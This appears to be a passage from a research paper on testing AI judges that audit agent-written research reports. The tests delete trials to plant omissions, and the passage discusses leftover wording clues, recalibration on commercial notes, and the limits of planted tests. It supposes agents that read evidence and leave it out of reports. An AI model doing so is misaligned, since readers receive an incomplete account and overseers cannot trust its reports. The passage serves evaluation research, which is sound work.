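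Wording left in a research report may also reveal a planted omission. Suppose an agent read the Pune trial and wrote that "results were mixed", and the auditor then deleted the trial but left that phrase. A careful judge could ask which results disagreed. If the agent had ignored the Pune trial from the start, it would probably have written that the trials agree, and the judge would have no such clue.

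Fox and colleagues checked how well their results held on 261 notes from commercial products, 87 of which had a verified omission. The flagging thresholds from the planted test did not work on these notes. After recalibration, the single fact-by-fact prompt still detected more omissions than the best basic judge, with half the false alarm rate. A planted test may therefore be better for choosing between judges than for predicting how many natural omissions a judge will miss.

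Dycke and Gurevych argue that a system that does not react to planted flaws will also fail on real papers, while success on planted flaws does not guarantee success on real ones. The second claim seems right, but the first is too strong. A real flaw may affect a whole paper and be easier to notice than one altered sentence. Similarly, a judge that overlooks one deleted trial might still notice that a report cites no contrary evidence.

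Deleting a trial from a finished report imitates an agent that read the trial and failed to use it. It doesn't imitate a failed search, because the judge can still find the trial among the documents supplied to it. To test whether a judge would notice a trial that the search missed, the auditor would have to remove the trial from those documents too and let the judge run its own searches.
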